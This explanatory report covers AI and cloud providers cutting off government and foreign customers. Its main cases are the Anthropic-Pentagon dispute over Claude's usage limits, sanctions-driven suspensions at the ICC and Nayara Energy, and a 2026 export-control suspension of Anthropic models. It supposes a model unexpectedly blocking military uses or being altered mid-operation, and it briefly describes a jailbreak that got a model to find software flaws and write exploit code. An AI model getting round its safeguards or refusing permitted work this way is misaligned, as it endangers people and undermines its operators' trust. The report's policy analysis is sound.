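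Israel's defence ministry has reduced its dependence on Microsoft. Globes cites estimates that by May 2026 military computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

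Civilian ministries are leaving Microsoft too. The Finance Ministry's digital and accounting departments decided in 2026 to replace Microsoft Office with Google's equivalent, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026). This may have had little to do with the cut-off, because the government had been encouraging ministries to move to Amazon and Google since those companies won the Nimbus tender in 2021.

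Berger warned that security agencies might stop relying on private companies if such cut-offs became common. But Israel's military has so far switched to other private companies, choosing the two that have reportedly given up the power to cut it off.

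## Anthropic and the Pentagon, autumn 2025 to March 2026

Anthropic only refused to widen the terms on which the Pentagon could use Claude, whereas Microsoft withdrew services from a government customer. The US government then removed Anthropic as a supplier, after the company had offered to help it switch to another.

The fullest account of the dispute is the August 2026 ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The judge sided with Anthropic on most points, and much of the ruling's technical detail comes from the company's executives. But the government did not dispute most of these facts, and the judge quotes emails from both sides.

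### Claude on military networks

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Ordinary Claude models may refuse to handle classified material, so Anthropic trained Claude Gov to work with it, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a filing in its appeals court case. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to spread the use of AI across the department.

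Military users had a looser usage policy than commercial customers. By January 2026 it allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The limit on weapons was fairly narrow. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and select and attack targets automatically, so Claude could help people choose targets.

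Both limits were purely contractual because Anthropic could neither see nor block what the department did with Claude after delivery. The company could have learned of a breach only from a leak or a candid official, and could then only have complained or tried to end the contract.

The department fought for months to remove limits that Anthropic could not enforce, probably because it expected to obey them. Government lawyers do not usually advise officials to sign a contract and ignore it, and the companies that ran the platforms had agreed to the same policy.

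### The "any lawful use" clause

In September 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's internal portal for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services, so any later concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to that rule.

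The clause would matter if, for example, an intelligence office bought the location records of a million Americans from a data broker and asked Claude to build a profile of each person. Amodei says that the government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them automatically on a huge scale. Anthropic's policy would presumably forbid this even if it was legal, while an "any lawful use" clause would permit it until Congress or a court prohibited it.

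The department's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge what is lawful. Toropin and O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says*, note that Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. He said that month he wanted sound constitutional advice from lawyers who did not try to be "roadblocks".

The location records example is close to what the two sides were arguing about. The department wanted to analyse bulk commercial data on US citizens, including their locations and web activity, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. This helps explain why the talks failed even though the department said it wanted neither of the prohibited uses. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans,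 "which is illegal", but Amodei was worried about surveillance that was still legal.

Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without a person involved, and that mistakes could kill American troops as well as civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but he says the department did not accept. Better models would weaken his objection to these weapons but make his concern about surveillance more serious.

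The department's case was partly practical. A senior official told Axios that there was a lot of grey area around the two limits, and that the military could neither negotiate each use with Anthropic nor risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Parnell also objected in principle to any company dictating the terms on which the military makes operational decisions.

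Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, complained that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and the company denies wanting one. Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but an officer who had to phone a company for permission during an attack could reasonably see that as a veto.

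Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. The evidence before the court did not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or the model's ability to do the job. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to how it had used Claude in the operation.

### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military, its partners or any other agency. He said the department might instead use the Defense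 Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. They were compatible as negotiating tactics, since both gave Anthropic a reason not to refuse. But they are much harder to reconcile as views about the product, because a department that really feared sabotage would be unlikely to want to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying it.

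On 26 February Amodei published his refusal. Anthropic said the department's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either limit. Amodei accepted that the military could choose its suppliers and promised a smooth handover if it chose someone else. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, asked why the government was having the argument in public and said officials should listen when a company turns down business because it fears the consequences. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the Pentagon of bullying.

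At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the department into obeying its terms of service instead of the constitution. Hegseth announced his own measures a little over an hour later, and the formal paperwork followed in early March.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Timing |
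|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | Immediate, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase Claude out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Anyone doing business with the military, who could no longer do any business with Anthropic | Immediate, though Anthropic was to serve the department for up to six months |
| Two supply chain risk designations, received 4 March | The department and its contractors, in their work on its contracts | Immediate |
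| Removal memo, 5 March | All parts of the department, and contractors working for it | Within 180 days |

Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. The company had been offering such help for weeks.

Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic was broader than the designations that followed. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, issued the same day as the ban, says he had no authority to impose it and argues that a designation could affect a contractor's use of Claude only on the department's contracts. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says the letter that arrived on 4 March matched this reading. In it, Amodei also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the handover took and the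 government allowed.

Among civilian agencies, the federal personnel office blocked Claude on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon also cancelled its $200 million agreement with Anthropic.

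### The written case and the last emails

Michael set out the official reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced it. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, which would leave the department running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said Anthropic had increased the risk by insisting on limits beyond those in the law, and then increased it further by its hostility in the press.

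The war with Iran made the concern about interference more urgent. In a court filing that month, government lawyers warned that a supplier with a veto might alter its model before or during combat, according to The Deep Dive's *DOJ Responds to Anthropic in Pentagon Lawsuit, Calls Blacklist ‘Lawful and Reasonable’*. But Anthropic could change only future models, which the department would test first.

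Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The letter about the designations arrived later that day. It is hard to believe Michael expected sabotage from a company he was trying to sign a contract with. His email fits better with an attempt to get a deal under pressure. The court later cited the email in finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

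### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the orders on 27 February. It said it had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Some employees of OpenAI and Google later supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

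OpenAI says it will not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But its published contract language begins by allowing the department to use its models "for all lawful purposes", nearly the same wording that Anthropic had refused to accept without its two exceptions. Most of the limits that follow depend on existing law and policy.

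OpenAI's contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department stopped requiring human control in some cases, this sentence would no longer prohibit those uses. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so later changes would not weaken the limits. The published language dates one directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023 but gives no date for "Department policy", so OpenAI's assurance may depend on wording elsewhere in the contract.

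The original language on surveillance was also fairly loose. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only in line with existing legal authorities. The Decoder criticised the latitude left by the phrase about lawful purposes. Many users sided with Anthropic, and the Claude app overtook ChatGPT to top the App Store. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press, and later apologised for the memo's tone.

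On 2 March OpenAI announced that it and the department had added stronger language to their agreement. The department agreed not to use the models intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying commercial data about them. It also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental, but the new language does cover purchased data, which had been an obstacle in Anthropic's talks.

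The Decoder noted that everyone was asking why the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI but not from Anthropic. One possible reason is that OpenAI accepted the department's principle, then wrote down its understanding of what the law already prohibited, while Anthropic wanted limits that went beyond the law. This difference may have become quite small by 4 March, when Michael thought a deal with Anthropic was close.

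OpenAI also argues that its limits are easier to enforce, and criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies. That is a fair description of Anthropic's position on the classified networks, where the company had firmer wording than OpenAI but could not check compliance. OpenAI kept some technical control despite accepting looser wording, because its models run only in the cloud, behind its own safeguards.

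That control has limits. OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which its contract does not permit. This argument is convincing for a drone that loses its connection, but less so for one that stays online and could take instructions from a model in the cloud. Surveillance may also be difficult to detect. A classifier can identify an analyst's request to combine several sets of records, but it may not be able to determine how the government obtained them or whether the people in them are American.

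Google later reached its own agreement, reportedly giving up more control over its safety settings. Of the four companies with Pentagon contracts (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI), only Anthropic had not been supplying its technology to a new internal military network. Smaller suppliers also benefited. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that defence AI start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and wealthy investors.

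### Replacing Claude

Claude was hardest to replace in the Maven Smart System, a military data platform built by the software company Palantir. During the war with Iran, Maven used Claude and classified data to suggest and rank targets. The department had declared Anthropic's products a security risk, but McNamee reports in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* that sources told The Washington Post the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready.

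A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026). Six days later, a district judge suspended the government's measures but left the department free to change suppliers. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

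OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 10 September, just after the 180 days had run out, Michael said the department had moved about 90% of its classified work away from Anthropic. He told reporters that Maven had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of September (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to the South Korean outlet iNews24, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month later than planned.

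Michael said the change had "been great", and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that replacing Claude had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both had reasons to call the change a success, since Michael had written the case for removing Anthropic and Palantir had to keep Maven working. But the military did replace Claude in about seven months, so any claim that it could not do without the model looks exaggerated.

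One anonymous official was less satisfied with the tools on GenAI.mil. The official pays for Claude at home and said it could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mainly complained that GenAI.mil could not run AI agents or connect to an email inbox. Adding Claude to the portal would not have fixed either problem, so the comparison does not show that Claude is better than its replacements.

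### Mythos

By April, parts of the government were interested in a new Anthropic model, Mythos. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, under which it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials beforehand, and on 17 April Amodei held talks at the White House about working together. According to news reports cited by the court, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos. NASA had reportedly begun deploying it, as had the NSA, which is part of the department that had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

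The judge considered this interest inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The interest could also reflect disagreement within the government, because the officials who secure computer networks may not have shared Hegseth's view of the company. In either case, officials did not regard Anthropic's models as interchangeable with those of its rivals, although Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many vendors to choose from.

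The department had depended on Claude mainly because the model was already built into classified systems, a problem that time and engineering could solve. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, since the leading developer can change from month to month. Having several suppliers makes losing one less disruptive, but it helps much less when one company has a model that the others cannot yet match, as officials seem to have believed about Mythos.

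## Cut-offs ordered by the provider's own government, 2025 to 2026

The US government could stop using Anthropic in its agencies because it was the customer. It has less direct power over a prosecutor in The Hague or a programmer in Berlin, but both may depend on American companies, and the government can order those companies to stop serving them, even if the companies have no complaint about them.

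### How an order reaches a foreign customer

A government imposes sanctions by naming a person or organisation and forbidding everyone under its jurisdiction to do certain kinds of business with them. The provider checks its customers against the list, its lawyers decide which services the ban covers, and it switches those services off. Officials do not have to mention an account or even know that it exists. In February 2025, for example, President Trump threatened penalties for anyone who gave the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court "financial, material, or technological support", which could easily include an email account.

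American companies that break such a ban risk civil fines or criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and $1 million, according to the Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Microsoft once paid about $3 million over more than 1,300 apparent sanctions violations involving Cuba, Iran, Syria and Russia, according to Singh's *U.S., Microsoft reach settlement over tech firm's sanctions violations*.

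Providers therefore risk more by complying too little than by complying too much. The terms are also vague. Zoé Paris, who works for a coalition of civil society groups that supports the court, told Justice Info that her colleagues ask themselves daily what "material support" and "providing services" mean. A company that is unsure may drop a customer it could lawfully have kept, which lawyers call overcompliance.

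Under export controls, a seller needs permission to send a controlled product or technology abroad, and sometimes to share it with a foreigner at home, which US law treats as a "deemed export". The provider of a hosted model has to comply by blocking users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that indirect use can count too. If a bank has built Claude into its own software, a foreign employee could reach a controlled model without opening an Anthropic account.

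For years the United States used export controls mainly to restrict AI chips and related equipment. Chips already sold keep working after the government bans further sales, but a provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours.

### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court tries people accused of genocide and war crimes. Trump sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. In May 2025 court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

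Microsoft said in a statement to Danish media that it had been in touch with the International Criminal Court from February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

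This denial contradicts little of the press coverage. The Associated Press had reported that one man lost his account, not that Microsoft had stopped serving the court. Microsoft agreed that someone had disconnected him but did not say who.

Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to end Khan's access (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He compared the court to Parliament, whose own digital service decides who can use its email. One MP replied that Khan had no reason to give up his account and that Microsoft had had to follow the sanctions. "We did," Milward said, before repeating that the court can switch its own users on and off.

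Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company returned to its earlier statement that it had been in contact with the court, but Briefly also reports that Microsoft maintained that the court made the decisions about user access. It is still unclear who disabled the account. That may matter less if Microsoft told the court that it could not lawfully keep serving Khan, because the court's staff would then have had little real choice.

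Microsoft also tried to limit the sanctions. In an email to a Dutch senator, Microsoft (2025) said that they had originally been much broader and that the Dutch government had helped to narrow them. It said it had held similar talks in Washington and could therefore continue serving the court. Microsoft had an obvious interest in presenting itself as the court's defender, but a Dutch government briefing note for a minister, CIO Rijk's *Kamervragen betreffende de rol van Microsoft bij Amerikaanse sancties* (2025), also describes continuous talks with the United States to limit the effects. A large American provider can expose its customers to US government orders but also be well placed to argue against them.

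The sanctions probably caused Khan bigger problems than the loss of his mailbox. He also lost access to his bank accounts in Britain, and several organisations stopped working with the court for fear of the sanctions. In May 2025 a lawyer for one of the court's American prosecutors said that the court's investigation in Sudan had stopped. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, later told Justice Info that the sanctions had slowed the prosecutor's office but were not stopping investigations. By then the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's officials.

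The court relies on American companies for much more than email. In 2022 a Chicago company that works with Microsoft signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract to provide the court with RelativityOne, a cloud service for storing and analysing evidence. The court keeps other evidence on a Boston company's platform. In September 2025 Reuters reported that Trump was considering sanctions on the whole court, which would forbid American companies to do business with it. Thorne thought this would halt the court's work.

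### Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian company with about 8% of the country's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The EU acted mainly because Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, owns 49.13% of Nayara. That stake is just below the 50% threshold in Anthropic's ownership rule, but Microsoft did not need to work out who owned Nayara, because the EU had sanctioned the company itself.

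Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams and other products. It presumably did so because it does a great deal of business in Europe and could be punished there, even though the EU is not its home government and Nayara had bought the services from its Indian subsidiary. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data, and accused Microsoft of relying on a "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025).

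Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order restoring the services, arguing that Microsoft had broken their contract. The court issued notice of the case on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the hearing. Microsoft said it was in talks with the EU about "service continuity" for Nayara, according to IANS's *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). The court closed the case but left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred, WorldECR (2025) reported.

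The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped. Microsoft may also have been reassured by the EU, or concluded that it had read the sanctions too broadly. It gave in before the hearing, so the judge never decided whether an Indian subsidiary has to follow European sanctions, and the next customer cannot rely on the case as a precedent.

Nayara benefited from having a contract with a local company and a local court that could act quickly. These advantages might not help against an American order, because an Indian judge could tell Microsoft to restore a service but could not protect the company from prosecution in the United States.

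Nayara's main problem was shipping its fuel, and getting its email back did not solve it. Shipowners wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. The company did not have enough storage for the fuel it could not ship and had to scale back its refinery, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

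That evening Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and asked Amazon's cloud to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Its older models stayed available. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to separate Americans from foreigners. An account may show an email address, a payment card and a rough location, but a French engineer in California can have an American card and address. Anthropic also may not know which of a business customer's employees is typing. Checking the identity documents of hundreds of millions of people would have taken far longer than one evening.

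The government's letter did not explain the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

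Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit code. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed. He said almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the order had a factual basis (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

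The government had more reason to worry about a jailbreak that removed Fable 5's safeguards completely than about this particular bypass. Only those safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, so such a jailbreak would have given any member of the public something close to Mythos 5. Nobody had reported one, however, and nationality was a poor test of who might misuse it, since an American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign spy. Officials may have chosen export controls because they could impose them at once, while their new system for vetting models before release was still voluntary and unfinished.

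Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. Two days earlier, it had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. It still supported that power, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It also warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, which had more safeguards, because officials could approve a short list of organisations much more easily than they could approve access for the general public.

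OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same day at the administration's request. Only about 20 government-approved customers could use it at first, and OpenAI did not name them. The company said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking systems, and that it did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold. OpenAI accepted the limits as a temporary step but did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

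OpenAI had not released Sol more widely, so no foreign ministry lost a service it was already using. But a ministry that wanted Sol could not get it just by paying and following the usage policy. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing company by company who got the newest models, with no law, process or oversight.

The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's safeguards and promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, advance copies of its threat reports, and staff and computing power for joint research. Foreign customers had no part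 in the negotiations that restored their service. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

### What foreign governments have done

The Dutch government did the most to protect the court, which sits in its territory. It pressed Washington to narrow the sanctions and contacted companies to discourage overcompliance. According to a foreign ministry briefing note, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen over bericht Microsoft sluit e mail ICC zonder pardon af* (2025), members of parliament wanted more and asked about the country's risky dependence on American technology companies. In December 2025 ministers told parliament that the court's member states were helping it become more independent and that it had already taken "several concrete steps". Justice Info's account of the briefing does not specify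 the steps.

The British government was much more cautious. In June 2025 a minister said the government had not discussed the suspension of Khan's account with Microsoft, according to Parallel Parliament's *International Criminal Court* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025) records that a month later another department declined to comment further, noting that Microsoft had strongly denied blocking the account. That denial concerned services to the court as a whole, so it was a weak reason for not discussing what had happened to Khan.

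The court itself made the clearest move away from an American product when it confirmed on 31 October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package developed by ZenDiS, a German public company. Germany had founded ZenDiS in 2022, well before the sanctions, so the court had an alternative it could adopt. In 2026, however, the court was still using Microsoft, and Thorne told Justice Info that it was unclear how far the switch had got. Anyone can run open-source software without a vendor's permission, but openDesk replaces only office programs, so the court would have to find other substitutes for its American evidence platforms. In a smaller but quicker step, the court was backing up evidence in 2025 in case Microsoft had to withdraw, according to Reuters.

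At the February 2026 hearing in London, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked what would stop the White House from suspending cloud services as it now imposes tariffs. Milward said that the United States had every economic reason to keep exporting technology to an ally, and described several protections. They would help with different problems:

| Protection Microsoft described | How it would help | What it would leave exposed |
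|---|---|---|
| Data centres in Britain | Computing capacity stays in the country | Microsoft still runs them and must obey US orders |
| Encryption added by the customer | Outsiders cannot easily read the data | The service can still stop |
| Azure Local, which can run disconnected | Some work can continue for a time | Other services, and longer interruptions |
| A promise to defend government customers in US courts | A judge might suspend the order | Service could stop before the judge rules |
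| A governance structure in the EU, which Britain could join | Europeans can scrutinise the company's decisions | US law still binds the parent company |

The ability to run disconnected looks most useful in an emergency, because it does not depend on a court or on Microsoft's continued cooperation. The promise to go to court is more useful against a threatened order than against one that takes effect immediately, as the order to Anthropic did. Microsoft said it already had contracts that committed it to supporting customers, but Charlie Maynard, another MP, thought it would obey if Washington insisted.

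The June order renewed the argument in Britain. Within a week, Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reported calls for action and concern that the country relied too heavily on American technology.

Many governments now want "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems that they control themselves, and American companies are willing to sell it to them. In July 2026 researchers at Stanford University found that the offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often change the form of a buyer's dependence instead of reducing it (Chang, 2026, *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*). The buyer gains more control over where its systems are and which country's laws apply, but not over the underlying technology. A ministry that bought such a system after the June order could have spent a great deal of money and still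 need American suppliers to keep it running.

### Trust in other American providers

Some critics argue that one such order damages trust in every American provider. The legal risk extends beyond the company that receives the order. A foreign customer who left Anthropic for OpenAI in June would have found that OpenAI's newest model also required US government approval. Switching to another American company protects a customer much less against the US government than against a single provider's decision. When Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 for breaking its terms, for example, Israel's military could move to Amazon and Google.

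There is some evidence that customers have noticed. Milward acknowledged to the MPs that Microsoft's EU customers were "particularly concerned", though he was trying to calm such fears. The court is also replacing Microsoft's office software, even though Microsoft says it lobbied to keep serving the court. Milward argued that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. He is probably right, but customers who trust Microsoft's intentions can still doubt that it could refuse an order.

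The loss of trust is much harder to blame on any single order. The MPs also mentioned Trump's threats over Greenland and his tariffs. Herman von Hebel, a former head of the court's administration, told Justice Info that digital sovereignty had become a priority everywhere since Trump returned to power, and that it had not even been a topic three years earlier. Buyers of American "sovereign" systems may distrust Washington, but evidently not enough to do without American companies. Whether they renew their contracts over the next few years will be better evidence of how deep that distrust goes than their speeches are.

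Customers also have fewer safe alternatives than the argument implies. Trump's order threatened any person or company that supported Khan, so a European provider with business in the United States would have had reason to drop him too. Using a European provider would not have protected Nayara, because the EU itself had imposed the sanctions against it.

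## The court rulings on retaliation, August to November 2026

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's measures in courts in San Francisco and Washington on the same day in March 2026. In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them in public. In September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the defence secretary could lawfully exclude a supplier that had refused an essential contract term. Both courts considered the same four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator.

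### Two statutes and two courts

The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The laws have different procedures for court review, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained.

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that a global electronics industry had left military networks open to attack. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, commanding troops or operating weapons. It applies only where there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

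Before using this power, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The department's own rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The law does not require a hearing for the supplier, presumably because Congress was thinking of foreign spies and saboteurs.

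The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Like the older law, it defines risk to include sabotage and malicious functions, but it also covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system's design so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Under the newer law, officials must normally give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but they can shorten the procedure when national security is urgently at stake.

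*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that only the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under the 2018 law, and that the designated company has 60 days to request a review. The older law has no such rule, so Anthropic could challenge its designation under that law in an ordinary district court. It also asked that court to strike down President Trump's order to federal agencies and the contractor ban that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced on social media.

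### Different results in the spring

Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the other designation, but the judges refused on 8 April. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that they expected the company to suffer "some degree of irreparable harm" and called its legal questions "novel and difficult". But the country was at war, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case database entry, quotes the judges comparing "financial harm to a single private company" with "judicial management" of how the military obtains vital AI. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

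The department could therefore keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law while Lin's order was in force. On 3 June it reviewed and reaffirmed that designation. Anthropic filed a second petition against the new decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the D.C. Circuit combined the two petitions.

### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment to the US constitution bars the government from punishing people or companies, including government contractors, for what they say. To win, Anthropic had to show that the constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still defend itself by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway.

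Government lawyers argued that the case involved no speech, only a contract dispute. Lin replied that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern, as the Supreme Court has said of negotiations with public sector unions. Anthropic's public discussion of what the government should be allowed to do with AI went well beyond the terms of one contract.

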